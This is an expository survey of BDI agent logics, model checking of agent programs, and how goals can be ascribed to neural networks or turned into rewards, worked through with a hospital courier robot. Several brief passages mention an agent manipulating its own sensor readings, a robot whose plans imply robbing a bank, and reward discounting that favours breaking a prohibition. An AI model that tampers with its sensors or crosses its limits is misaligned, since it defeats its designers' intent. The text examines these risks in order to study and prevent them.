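Rao and Georgeff designed an ideal interpreter that follows their logic closely, and then explained why nobody could use it. Its beliefs, desires and intentions are closed under logical consequence, and no program can compute everything this requires. A theorem prover could also take an unlimited time to reach an answer, while the robot has to act. They therefore made three simplifications in their practical system:

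1. The program stores only simple facts about the present, without "or" or "if".
2. Information about how to bring about future states goes into the plans, which they regard as a special kind of belief.
3. A stack of plans represents each intention, in place of a set of trees.

Because of the first simplification, the courier can't store the belief G(d → w), that the patients are awake whenever the medicine is in ward 3. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, this belief turned waking the patients into a goal. The program avoids that result partly because it can't represent what the robot would need to know to foresee the noise, so the programmer has to foresee it and write suitable contexts. Many later languages allow rules of inference among the beliefs, but programmers mostly use them for fixed definitions.

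Many of these languages also treat the absence of a belief as a negative belief. If the robot has no information about the lift, "not broken(lift)" is true, and the robot sets off as if it knew that the lift worked. The same treatment lets the courier keep its goal after a power cut, because it has no stored belief that it has delivered the medicine. Herzig and Longin's definition also allows this. In the language Jason, the programmer can store explicit negative beliefs to distinguish believing that something is false from having no belief about it.

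The goals in these programs don't obey axiom D either. De Silva and colleagues note that a language may require each declarative goal to be consistent without requiring that all the goals be achievable together, and that such goals are more like the desires in the logics. Most languages also can't take an arbitrary temporal formula as a goal. They may offer maintenance goals, which typically make the agent act when a condition fails, as when a robot recharges a low battery. Acting then is too late if the goal is to keep patients asleep, unless the programmer adds a second condition that warns of the noise.

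In 2017, Herzig and colleagues concluded that the practical and formal approaches had developed separately, without influencing each other, and that there was no agreed logical account of intentions. The survey by De Silva and colleagues gives a more favourable history, in which new semantics led to new language features and vice versa. The two groups may disagree because they count different things as theory. Much of the work in the survey concerns operational semantics, which specifies how each step of a program changes its stored data. That work has clearly influenced the languages, but it is very different from a modal logic of intention.

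The 2017 verdict still seems slightly too harsh. Rao and Georgeff's air-traffic system, OASIS, which was being tested at Sydney airport in 1995, ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once. The agent that scheduled landings followed single-minded commitment, so one of the logic's axioms did shape a working system. However, by including only the most fuel-efficient trajectories in the aircraft agents' plans, the programmers had made part of the choice that the logic assigns to the agent.

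### Beliefs and intentions with dates

A stack shows what each step is for, but not when the robot will perform it. In 2009, the computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed treating intention revision as a problem of database management. A planner decides what to do, and a database stores the resulting intentions alongside the agent's beliefs and keeps them all consistent with one another. His proposal was largely informal, and *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) developed it into a logic.

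In their logic, every fact and action has a date. An intention is a pair (a, t), meaning that the agent intends to perform action a at moment t, and the agent can intend at most one action for each moment. The theory separates two kinds of belief. Strong beliefs concern what is possible or inevitable, whatever the agent goes on to do. Weak beliefs are what follows when one adds the assumption that the agent will carry out its intentions:

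weak beliefs = consequences of (strong beliefs + "the agent does a at t" for every intention (a, t))

This answers the problem of Little Nell, in which a rescuer who is confident that he will succeed loses his reason to act. The courier robot's belief that the medicine will arrive is a weak belief, because it depends on the robot's own plan. The planner uses only the strong beliefs, which allow that the medicine might never arrive, so the robot still has a reason to go.

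The theory also needs a rule about preconditions. The robot can sensibly intend to ride the lift at moment 1 before it knows whether the lift will be free, but not if it believes that the lift will be occupied. Van Zee and colleagues therefore treat preconditions as assumptions, which the agent need not believe but must not disbelieve. They call beliefs and intentions coherent if the strong beliefs don't rule out a course of events in which the agent performs all its intended actions with their preconditions satisfied. Suppose the robot intends to collect the medicine at moment 0 and hand it over at moment 2. Its strong beliefs must then be consistent with

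◇₀ ⋁ₓ pre(collect, x, hand over)₀

In words, it is possible at moment 0 that, for some action x, the precondition holds for collecting the medicine, doing x, and then handing the medicine over. The logic must treat the sequence as a unit because actions that are possible separately may be impossible together. Their example is a household robot that can afford food or cleaning equipment, but not both.

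### A new order

When new information and a new intention arrive, the agent first revises its strong beliefs, using standard principles of belief revision. Its intentions play no part in this step, which prevents wishful thinking. It then revises its intentions. Let I be the old set of intentions, i the new intention and I′ the result. The theory has five postulates:

- P1: I′ is coherent with the agent's beliefs.
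- P2: If i is coherent with those beliefs by itself, I′ contains i.
- P3: If all of I is coherent together with i, the agent keeps everything and adds i.
- P4: I′ contains nothing that was not in I or equal to i.
- P5: The agent drops no more than necessary, so putting back any of the dropped intentions would make the set incoherent.

Suppose that the courier intends to collect the medicine at moment 0, ride the lift at moment 1 and hand over the medicine at moment 2. Before it starts, a doctor orders it to take blood to the emergency room, on the ground floor, at moment 1. The revision then goes as follows:

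1. The robot can't ride the lift and carry the blood at the same moment, so it can't simply add the new intention.
2. It believes that it can carry the blood, so by P2 it adopts that intention.
3. It drops the intention to ride the lift at moment 1.
4. It also drops the intention to hand over the medicine at moment 2, because it will still be on the ground floor.
5. By P5 it keeps the intention to collect the medicine at moment 0, since it can do that before it carries the blood.

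The robot's strong beliefs haven't changed, and it still believes a later delivery is possible. But it no longer has the weak belief that the medicine will be in ward 3 after moment 2. Oddly, it still intends to collect medicine that it doesn't intend to deliver. P5 requires this because the database doesn't record that the robot was collecting the medicine in order to deliver it.

Van Zee and colleagues deliberately leave goals out of the theory, but they acknowledge that information about goals would let an agent replace an intention instead of discarding it. The courier could then ride the lift one moment later. Without that information, the planner has to detect that d has lost its plan and propose new dates. The interpreter's stack, by contrast, connects collecting the medicine to delivering it, but it has no dates, so it cannot show that the two orders clash.

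P2 also gives the new intention priority over all the old ones. If the order had been to polish the floor at moment 1, the robot would still have given up the delivery. The theory assumes that the agent has already decided to accept the order, so the planner has to apply Bratman's idea that existing intentions should filter new options.

Which intentions an agent keeps can also depend on whether it processes messages together or one at a time. In an example from van Zee and colleagues, an agent intends to visit the dentist and then eat. It learns that it can't eat after the dentist, and it adopts a new intention to see a film at the time of the meal. If it processes both messages at once, it keeps the dentist visit and replaces the meal with the film. If it first processes the message that it can't eat after the dentist, it may drop the dentist visit to keep the meal and then drop the meal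 for the film, leaving only the film. A robot that processes its messages one at a time can therefore drop intentions it could have kept.

### What the representation theorem establishes

The main theorem states that a revision method satisfies all the postulates if and only if it can be generated, as described below, from a plausibility ordering of models and a selection function that picks a set of intentions. A designer could choose both. A model is a tree of possible futures with one path marked as the actual one. The new strong beliefs are those that hold in the most plausible models of the new information, and the selection function picks the new intentions in light of those beliefs. The ordering must rank all the paths within one tree equally, so that the robot's plans can't affect what it finds plausible. The result covers beliefs up to a fixed future moment, because a single formula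 can't in general describe an infinite future.

The part about beliefs is informative because it turns a list of principles into a definite procedure. The part about intentions adds much less, because the theorem requires the selection function to meet five conditions that restate P1 to P5. When the robot could restore coherence by dropping either of two old intentions, the postulates don't determine which should go. The paper's example method keeps the new intention and then goes through the old ones in order of date, keeping each that still fits.

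Coherent intentions can also commit an agent to actions it never chose. The household robot might intend to buy food at moment 0 and equipment at moment 2, without enough money for both, when it could only get more by robbing a bank at moment 1. The two intentions are coherent, and the robot may weakly believe that it will rob the bank. Van Zee and colleagues suggest giving the robot a strong belief that it won't commit a robbery in any possible future, or removing robbery from its available actions. The first remedy turns a prohibition into a belief about what is possible, which the robot might later revise. Removing the action is safer, but it only works for actions that are never acceptable, so it wouldn't work for the courier, which has to be able to use the lift.

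### Model checking an agent program

Testing a program covers only the situations that the testers try. Model checking automatically explores every possible run of a system, or of a simplified model of it, and checks whether a formula is true on each. Dennis and colleagues apply it to the actual code of BDI programs, using a modified Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in a run and try each alternative.

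They check what the agent chooses given its beliefs. They use formulas such as G Bel ¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening) instead of G ¬bad (nothing bad ever happens). G Bel ¬bad is stronger than G ¬Bel bad, which a robot with no sensors could satisfy by having no beliefs about the matter. The checker supplies the agent with possible combinations of sensor readings and messages, including some that would be unlikely in practice, and follows what the agent does in each case, so it doesn't need a detailed model of the world.

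Their three case studies are:

- **A rescue robot** searches a grid of three squares by three for a buried person. They proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square.
- **Satellites** take up positions in a formation and switch fuel lines if a thruster fails. With no failures possible, the check covered 33 states and took 10 seconds. When any of three thrusters could fail, one check covered 16,609 states and took nearly 80 minutes.
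- **A car with adaptive cruise control** accelerates only if it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front.

The satellite study gives the best evidence that the method is useful, because the team had written and tested the code before trying to verify it. Model checking exposed cases that testing had missed, such as news of a broken thruster arriving after the satellite had already abandoned its manoeuvre, and the team added plans to deal with them. For one property, however, the team could allow only one thruster to fail, because including the others made the problem too large.

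The courier's rules contain a similar fault. The engineer wants to prove that the robot never rides the lift unless it believes the delivery is urgent or the patients are awake. Suppose the delivery isn't urgent and the patients are awake, so the interpreter selects the second rule for go_up and calls the lift. Before the lift arrives, the patients fall asleep and the monitor reports this. The interpreter updates the robot's beliefs but doesn't recheck the rule's context, which it checked only when it selected the plan. It then executes the next step, ride_lift, and the robot wakes the patients.

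A model checker would find this run, since it tries every change in the monitor's signal after every action. The engineer can repair the program by making the ride a separate subgoal, with rules that check for urgency or wakefulness and contain only the step ride_lift. If the robot has no other intention to pursue, the interpreter then checks the context and starts the ride in the same cycle.

Even the repaired program guarantees only that the robot acts properly on what it believes. If the monitor wrongly reports that sleeping patients are awake, the robot may wake them on a routine delivery without violating the property. Dennis and colleagues accept this limit because a proof about the real world would rest on assumptions about sensors, motors and people, which a detailed model tends to hide in its code. They prefer to state these assumptions as separate premises. In the rescue study,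 they could prove that the robot finds the person, assuming that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. In the cruise-control study, they relied on a safe-distance formula that other researchers had verified, and assumed that the car calculates the distance correctly. To show that the courier lets patients sleep, an engineer would likewise need separate evidence that the monitor is reliable.

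## What would make a statement about goals true of a neural network

An engineer can find out what a BDI program is pursuing by printing its list of goals. A courier robot controlled by a trained network has no such list, although people also describe it as having goals. If a nurse says that the robot has the goal of getting the medicine to ward 3, what about the network would make her statement true?

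### The linking problem

Write θ for the network's parameters, h for what the robot has sensed and done so far, and φ for a formula such as F d. To solve the linking problem is to find a condition C such that

Goal φ is true of the network after h if and only if C(θ, h, φ).

C may mention the numbers inside the network and what the robot would do in other situations. It may mention the robot's beliefs only if it also specifies what makes it true that the robot has them, because otherwise we would be explaining one ascription with another. C must also fail for some formulas, or the nurse's statement carries no information. In the possible-worlds model, C must determine the arrows of the goal relation, which the modeller has so far drawn by hand.

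C leaves out what the engineers intended. Including their intentions would give different goals to the two couriers with different reward functions but identical parameters. That difference might matter for assigning blame, but it would never help anyone predict what either robot will do. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) also look only at the machine, and contrast their approach with a method for discovering agents that considers how the system came to exist.

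*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) states that what it means to attribute cognitive properties to an artificial agent remains an unanswered question. It also states that developers specify an AI agent's values and implement them as constraints. This description fits a courier with hand-written plan rules, but applying it to a trained network assumes an answer to the question that C is meant to settle.

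### What a network knows

Knowledge is the one attitude with a standard answer. Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and colleagues developed it for networks of communicating computers, in a framework called interpreted systems. Each agent has a local state, such as the contents of its memory. A global state combines the local states of all the agents with the state of their surroundings, and it is reachable if it occurs in some possible run. Then:

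"The agent knows φ" is true at global state s if and only if φ is true at every reachable global state in which the agent has the same local state as in s.

For a neural network, the natural local state is its activations, the numbers it computes between its inputs and outputs, including any it carries over to the next moment. Suppose that one activation is 1 when the monitor reports sleeping patients and 0 otherwise, and that the monitor never fails. Then the patients are asleep in every reachable state where that activation is 1, so the robot knows ¬w in those states. The local states determine the arrows, so nobody has to draw them by hand. The axioms of S5 hold because having the same local state sorts the global states into separate groups.

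The drawback of this definition is that the robot can count as knowing things it never uses. If every parameter leading out of that activation is zero, the monitor's report can't affect the robot's driving, but the robot still knows that the patients are asleep. Or suppose that the painters' van, parked outside the pharmacy window, darkens one camera pixel to a shade that nothing else produces. The robot then knows that the door of ward 3 is white, even though it drives off to look for a green door.

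In *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, Alechina and Logan point out that this definition can make an agent know everything that will be true at the next moment. This happens when only one global state contains the agent's present local state and only one state can follow it. They object that an agent in a deterministic system doesn't necessarily know what comes next. Large networks seem especially prone to this problem, since their thousands of finely graded activations will rarely repeat exactly. Alechina and Logan also find the definition roundabout, because an agent's knowledge is supposed to depend on its local state, yet a model checker has to examine every global state that shares that local state to evaluate a single formula.

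The answer also depends on which runs the modeller counts as possible. If she includes only runs like those in training, ward 3 has a green door in every reachable state, so the robot knows g before it has looked at anything. If she adds a run in which painters repaint the door, the robot may no longer know g, even though the network has not changed.

The definition also doesn't extend easily to belief. Every state shares a local state with itself, so whatever the robot knows is true. But beliefs can be false, like the courier's belief that the door is green. To define belief, a modeller can rank the states that share a local state by plausibility and keep only the most plausible, but the activations don't come with such a ranking.

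### Grounding desire and intention

Goals are harder still. The robot can't tell two situations apart if its local state is the same in both, but this doesn't determine which situations it is trying to reach.

Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, calls a theory of agency computationally grounded if one can interpret it in terms of some concrete computational model. Without this, he argues, theorists can't claim that their formulas express properties of real systems. In a passage quoted by Alechina and Logan, Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek complain that there is usually no precise relationship between accessibility relations and any such model. The complaint is strongest for desire and intention, because their accessibility relations have no counterpart to sameness of local state. The problem also affects practice. Alechina and Logan cite researchers who,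 to model-check BDI programs, represented beliefs as a finite list of formulas instead of an accessibility relation.

One proposal uses a fixed translation from the contents of an agent's memory locations into statements about the world. If the location for a temperature sensor contains 20, the agent believes that it is 20 degrees outside. A second sensor may give it a contradictory belief, and a broken one may leave it with no belief. A similar translation turns memory contents into goals. The agent doesn't need a list of sentences, so the method also applies to a neural network, with activations as the memory locations.

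This makes the truth condition definite, but somebody still has to choose the translation. One engineer might translate a high value of activation 512 as "the robot has the goal that the medicine be in ward 3", and another as "the robot has the goal of reaching a green door". Both translations are grounded in Wooldridge's sense, so C has to determine which is correct.

De Lima, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes*, compute the arrows for desire from a stored list of beliefs. The list may contain two special words, "good" for a reward and "bad" for a punishment. An agent desires whatever it explicitly believes would bring a reward, and is averse to whatever it believes would bring a punishment. Suppose the courier's list contains

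d → good, w → bad, d → w.

A state is attractive if it makes at least one desire true, and repulsive if it makes at least one aversion true. The agent is completely attracted to φ if every state where φ holds is attractive, and realistically attracted to φ if this is so among the states that fit its beliefs. Repulsion works in the same way. The courier comes out as follows:

- It is completely attracted to d. It isn't completely repelled by d, because there are states with a delivery and sleeping patients.
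- It is both realistically attracted to d and realistically repelled by it, because every delivery it considers possible wakes the patients. De Lima and colleagues call this realistic ambivalence.
- It isn't attracted to w, because the patients could wake without a delivery.

The last result seems to avoid turning the side effect into a goal, but this depends on what else the robot believes. If it believes that only a delivery will wake the patients tonight (w → d), then every state it considers possible in which they wake also includes a delivery. The robot is then realistically attracted to waking them, though also repelled by it.

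The framework is more practical than models that list every world, because a program can work directly from the stored lists. For a card game in which four players each hold five cards from a pack of 50, a model that lists every world needs 5.5 × 10²³ states. Sam Leask's thesis, *GROVE*, takes a similar approach, basing intention revision on constraints and preferences on the possible future executions of an agent's plans. Both start from an agent that already stores sentences or plans. For a network without them, the three main candidates for C are a stored item, the best interpretation of behaviour, and an internal representation with the right causal role.

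### A stored item

On this answer, an agent has the goal φ if the place where it stores its goals contains an item with the content φ. BDI programs meet this condition by design, and so do some systems that contain neural networks. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, which are programs built around a large language model. The program keeps files of observations, plans and goals in ordinary English, and passes the relevant parts to the model whenever the agent has to decide something.

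Their main example comes from Park and colleagues, who in 2023 placed such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent then invited every resident, asked them what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a desire that P is a sentence of the form "You desire that P" in the agent's memory.

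But a sentence in a file does nothing by itself. Smallville's agents select memories by importance and relevance, and a sentence affects what an agent does only if the program selects it, and then only through the language model's response. The network's parameters determine whether it treats the sentence as a goal, and whether it connects "ward 3" with the ward or with a green door, so the linking problem comes back. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count the sentence as a desire only because it comes with the right dispositions to act. In the party example, the sentence, the behaviour and the causal connection between them all point to the same goal, so the example can't help to choose between the three answers.

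### The best interpretation of behaviour

The second answer does not refer to what is inside the network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring about P if one's beliefs were true. Dennett's intentional stance is closely related. Both give C the form "the best account of what the robot would do, in every situation, treats φ as its goal".

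The training runs fit both ward 3 and the green door as the robot's goal, but because of the phrase "in every situation", C also covers what the robot would do if ward 3 had a white door and the laundry a green one. Observers may never see such a run, which limits their evidence but doesn't count against the definition.

A better objection applies even when the observer has all possible evidence. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows a system's complete policy, including the probability of each action after any sequence of inputs. The theorist then invents an environment that the system might "believe" it is in and a success signal that the system can't observe. If no other policy would make success more likely to occur at least once in that environment, the theorist may attribute that belief and that goal to the system.

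Every system provably has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. If success comes at the first moment whatever a robot does, every policy is optimal, including that of a robot with no motor. For any deterministic system, one can also construct an environment in which its policy is the only optimal one, even if the system is a courier robot that only drives in circles. So the existence of a goal that fits a robot's behaviour perfectly, and fits no other behaviour, does not distinguish that robot from other deterministic systems.

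The interpretations are also not unique. If the courier takes the medicine to the laundry, it may want the medicine in ward 3 and believe that the laundry is ward 3, or it may want the medicine in the laundry. The invented environment contains both the belief and the goal, and the theorist can change one and adjust the other to fit the same behavior.

Attributed beliefs can depend on goals even more than this. Suppose the courier carries several doses and tries one door after another, and that success means getting at least one dose to ward 3. If the first delivery succeeded, nothing the robot does later can change that, so its later actions matter only if the first delivery failed. One permissible way to update the robot's attributed beliefs is therefore to assume at every step that it hasn't yet succeeded, even if it has. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. They also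 show how to build another attribution whose beliefs follow the ordinary rules of probability, and which gives each policy the same probability of success as the first attribution does. We therefore can't tell from the robot's behaviour whether it assumes at the second door that it has failed so far.

McGregor and colleagues consider the lack of uniqueness a strength, because it reflects Dennett's view that taking the intentional stance is a choice. Dennett can also reply that an interpretation must be useful for prediction, which rules out the trivial ones. But usefulness depends on who is predicting. Someone who knows the whole policy can predict the system's behaviour without attributing goals to it. Someone who has seen only the training runs has to choose between ward 3 and the green door as the goal before the system's behaviour distinguishes them. A preference for simple interpretations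 doesn't obviously favour ward 3, since "green door" may be the simpler description for a system that works with camera pixels.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) expects many people to find Dennett's criterion "too interpretivist", because it seems to make agency depend on the observer. He looks for good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. For free will, he also requires that the agent's intentional states be the causes that make a difference to what it does. If the same requirement applies to goals, C has to depend on what happens inside the network.

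### An internal representation with the right causal role

Representationalists in philosophy hold that beliefs and desires are states inside the agent that stand for things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote an estimate from 2011 that probably most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some version of this view about belief. For the courier, it suggests a condition with three parts:

1. Some pattern r in the network's activations or parameters represents d.
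2. Together with the robot's information about its surroundings, r helps to select actions that would lead to d if that information were correct.
3. Changing r so that it represents delivery to ward 5 would send the robot to ward 5.

Under this condition, we don't credit the robot with anything merely because information is present, so the unused signal from the monitor no longer counts. The condition also distinguishes a courier that has a goal from one that merely happens to arrive. Alechina and Logan point out that many agents run on simple reactions to their surroundings, such as turning right when an obstacle is on the left. A network could deliver medicine through thousands of such reactions, with no single pattern that anyone could change to redirect it. A strict representationalist would say that this courier has no goal, however reliably it delivers. That verdict has practical value,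 even if the nurse may find it strange, because giving the robot a new destination would mean changing the reactions one by one.

The best objection to the first part is that it's unclear what makes r represent ward 3 rather than a green door. The two always occurred together in training, so r was active for both. Biehl and Virgo give a precise account of how internal states can stand for beliefs, which shows how much freedom remains in choosing an interpretation. They interpret a machine by mapping each of its internal states to probabilities for some hidden fact. The map is consistent if, whenever the machine receives an input, its new state maps to exactly the probabilities that Bayes' theorem requires. If the machine's actions are also optimal given those probabilities and some reward, they call the machine together with this interpretation an agent.

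Suppose that the courier has to learn whether ward 3 is on the left or the right of a corridor. Signs point to the correct side four times in five. The robot stores a single number n, which goes up by one at each sign pointing left and down by one at each sign pointing right. Its wheels point left when n is above zero and right when n is below zero. Interpret n as the belief that ward 3 is on the left with probability

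4ⁿ / (4ⁿ + 1).

This value is 0.8 after one sign to the left and 16/17, or about 0.94, after two, as Bayes' theorem requires. If the reward is 1 for every moment the wheels point towards ward 3, the robot acts optimally, so it is an agent that wants to face ward 3.

But nothing in the calculation is specific to ward 3. Every number would stay the same if "the green door" replaced "ward 3" throughout. Biehl and Virgo say that the hidden facts and the reward belong to the interpretation and need no physical counterpart in the machine or its surroundings. The agent's model may also be wrong, as long as its reasoning is consistent.

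Their condition also requires beliefs to follow Bayes' theorem exactly. If the courier's counter can't go above 3, another sign to the left leaves n at 3, although the probability should rise from 64/65 to 256/257. This interpretation then fails, even though the robot still turns the same way as before after any run of signs to the left. Biehl and Virgo exclude approximate reasoning to keep the definitions simple. A trained network that only roughly follows Bayes' theorem would need a looser condition, which would presumably admit more interpretations.

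Even so, the third answer seems best for an engineer. It is the only one that directly concerns what would happen if someone changed the network, and it explains why a decision stored inside a robot differs from a habit that produces the same movements. It still relies on behaviour, because the content of r depends on how r responds in situations where ward 3 and green doors don't occur together. But it leaves the theorist less freedom, because the same r has to account for all of those responses.

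Some philosophers would consider all three answers insufficient. On the hedonic theory of desire, to desire P is to be disposed to feel pleasure when P seems true, so a network without feelings would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could know that visiting aliens had desires while being unsure whether they had any experiences. That seems right for a hospital's purposes, because staff need to know where the robot is taking the medicine whether or not it has feelings.

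### Matching the formula's words to the network's distinctions

Even once the form of C is settled, d still has to correspond to something inside the network. In the engineer's vocabulary, d means "the medicine is in ward 3". The network receives pixels and wheel positions, and training may have led it to distinguish doors by colour and corridors by length, and to detect when somebody lifts the box out of its tray. None of these features is the same as d, although some combination of them was present exactly when d was true in training. AI safety researchers call finding such a match ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model of the world includes.

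A match can also fail when the network learns more. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that is meant to keep a region at a certain temperature and that models the world as moving atoms. If it replaces this model with one from quantum physics, which may not refer to atoms, its goal no longer has a definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

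One way around the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the readings are only a proxy for what the designers care about, and the agent may try to manipulate them.

De Blanc proposes instead to translate each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into several with a probability for each, and to score the result using the old goal. His program searches for the translation under which the two models best predict each other's changes and sensor readings. He tests it on an agent in a corridor that the agent models as four squares but that turns out to have five. The agent can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of the program. The third column shows how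 each new square scores under this translation for de Blanc's goal of standing at the right end, and the last column shows the scores for a different goal, standing on the third of the four old squares.

| New square | Matching old square | Score for "right end" | Score for "third square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
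| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

As expected, the agent should still go to the right end. The last column shows a problem, though. "Third from the left" and "second from the right" are the same square in the old model but different squares in the new one, where the translation gives the second from the right. The designer may have meant that square or the third from the left, and neither model records which. The courier has the same problem with ward 3 and the green door, because both descriptions picked out one place until the painters came.

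De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also needs both models as explicit tables of states, with a goal defined on the old model. For a trained network, someone would have to extract those tables first.

### Logical formulas in network weights

Researchers have proved exact results that connect modal and temporal formulas with neural networks, and these can look like a solution to the linking problem. In 2007, Artur d'Avila Garcez, Luís Lamb and Dov Gabbay presented connectionist modal logic, which translates modal rules into small networks, one for each possible world. Connections between the networks represent the accessibility relation.

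Later results concern networks of kinds that engineers already use. A graph neural network takes in a set of points joined by lines, gives each point some numbers, and repeatedly updates them using the numbers of its neighbours. To compute Bel g with such a network, let the points be the four worlds of the first section, and let each world v start with g(v) = 1 if the door is green there and 0 if it is white. Three updates are enough:

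1. n(v) = 1 − g(v)
2. s(v) = the sum of n(u) over all worlds u that v leads to, cut off at 1
3. b(v) = 1 − s(v)

The result b(v) is 1 exactly when g is true in every world that v leads to. For belief, world 4 leads only to world 2, where the door is green. So s(4) is 0 and b(4) is 1, meaning Bel g is true at world 4. Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that a standard type of graph network can compute every formula of graded modal logic, which adds counting to modal logic, as in "φ holds in at least three accessible worlds". They also proved that these networks can compute no other properties of points that are expressible in first-order logic, the usual logic of "all" and "some".

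This network has correct parameters for Bel g and computes whether the robot described by the arrows believes that the door is green. The network itself doesn't hold that belief. With the arrows for knowledge, the same parameters compute Know g. World 4 then leads to worlds 2 and 4, so s(4) is 1 and b(4) is 0, and the robot doesn't know that the door is green. With arrows for goals, the same parameters would compute Goal g. So nothing in the parameters makes the formula a statement about belief or about goals. Solving the linking problem requires finding the arrows, but here they are part of the input.

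A similar result holds for transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. In 2024, Andy Yang, David Chiang and Dana Angluin studied a simplified transformer in which each step of attention selects a single position in a text. They proved that such networks can recognise exactly those sets of finite sequences that LTL formulas define. So, with some choice of parameters, one could read the log of a night's deliveries and decide whether the courier obeyed the rule G(¬w ∧ ¬urgent → X ¬lift). That network would be a monitor, which classifies logs equally accurately whether or not they contain violations and has no tendency to bring about either kind.

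The theorem would come closer to describing goals if the network controlled the robot. Suppose someone extracted the formula "open the gripper if and only if there is a green door ahead and the robot has picked up the medicine" from the courier's network. This would be very useful, because it predicts that the robot will keep holding the medicine when it reaches the white door. But the formula gives the robot's rule for acting without specifying the goal that the rule serves. The robot might be aiming for ward 3 and mistakenly believe that a green door marks it, or it might be aiming for the green door itself.

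Two networks can also compute this formula in different ways. One may store its destination as a separate pattern, which an engineer could change to send the robot to a blue door, while the other has the colour green built into many different reactions.

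## Training and checking a system against a formally stated goal

Engineers can use a goal formula to train a network without knowing what makes the formula true of the network. They can turn the formula into a reward, which shapes the network's parameters in the usual way. Because the formula is explicit, they can also ask which goals a robot can learn and check whether the trained robot meets its goal.

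### From a formula to a reward

Suppose that ward 3 shares its floor with a night ward. The night ward offers a shortcut, but the robot must never enter it. Let n mean "the robot is in the night ward". The order "deliver to ward 3, never entering the night ward" is then

F d ∧ G ¬n

This formula is true or false of a whole course of events, but reinforcement learning needs a score at each moment. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) describes the standard four-step method for turning the formula into such scores.

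First, the engineer writes a labelling function. It takes the state of the hospital and returns the basic sentences that are true in it, such as d or n.

Second, a standard algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads these labels one moment at a time. The courier's automaton needs three states and starts in "pending":

| Current state | If n is true | If d is true and n is false | If both are false |
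|---|---|---|---|
| pending | violated | delivered | pending |
| delivered | violated | delivered | delivered |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

A Büchi automaton, the type used for infinite runs, accepts a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. Here the accepting state is "delivered". A run that satisfies the formula enters this state and never leaves it.

Third, the policy receives the automaton's state along with the robot's own situation. Two couriers may stand in the same corridor with the same load, and only the automaton's state shows that one of them has already cut through the night ward.

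Fourth, the robot earns 1 point at every moment the automaton spends in "delivered" and 0 at every other moment.

If c means "the robot is in its charging dock", then F G c requires the robot to stay there permanently from some moment on. No finite part of a run can show that this final stay has begun. For formulas like this, Jackermeier and Abate's automata therefore include jumps, which the policy can take as extra actions to commit the robot to staying in the dock from then on.

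Researchers often use a variant of LTL over finite sequences for runs that end, such as a single night shift. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) explains that every formula of this variant has a simpler automaton, which accepts a run if the run ends in an accepting state. The log of a finished shift is then enough to determine whether each half of the courier's formula is true.

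### The cost of discounting

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so that a point earned t moments from now counts as γᵗ, for some γ slightly below 1. This can change which policy is best. Suppose the careful route to ward 3 takes 20 moments and always succeeds. A quicker route takes 5 moments, but one time in ten the robot strays into the night ward on the way. The formula favours the careful route, which satisfies it with probability 1 rather than 0.9. Leaving out a factor that both routes share, the discounted rewards are:

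- γ = 0.99: careful 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, quick 0.9 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.86
- γ = 0.999: careful 0.98, quick 0.90

Raising γ solves the problem in this hospital but not in a larger one, where the careful route takes 200 moments and scores 0.82 even with γ = 0.999.

One remedy is to discount only at visits to accepting states, so that a slow delivery is not penalized. Jackermeier and Abate discuss this option but mostly discount at every time step, because they want efficient robots and will accept a slightly lower probability of success. That trade-off is reasonable if failure means a late delivery, but much less so for G ¬n, which the engineer meant as a prohibition.

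### Reward machines

An automaton only accepts or rejects runs, while a reward machine also assigns a reward to each step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines one as a finite set of states with a starting state, possibly some terminal states, a rule for moving between states when the labels change, and a rule that gives each state its own reward function. In the simplest kind, the reward for each move between states is a single number.

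In their example, which is similar to the courier, an office robot has to fetch coffee and bring it to a desk without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in one state and moves to a second when the robot picks up the coffee. If the robot then reaches the desk, the machine gives 1 point and stops. If the robot breaks a decoration before delivering the coffee, the machine stops and gives no points.

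A machine built on this pattern for the courier robot would give 1 point and stop when the medicine arrived, and would stop without giving a point if the robot entered the night ward first. The machine encodes the formula ¬n U (d ∧ ¬n), which is weaker than the order because the robot can drive home through the night ward without penalty after the machine has stopped.

To enforce G ¬n, the machine has to keep running. Suppose it gives 1 point for every moment it spends in "delivered", and the engineer scores each run by its long-run average instead of a discounted sum. A run that satisfies the formula averages 1, because a finite delay before delivery doesn't affect the long-run average, and every other run averages 0. The expected score therefore equals the probability that the robot satisfies the formula.

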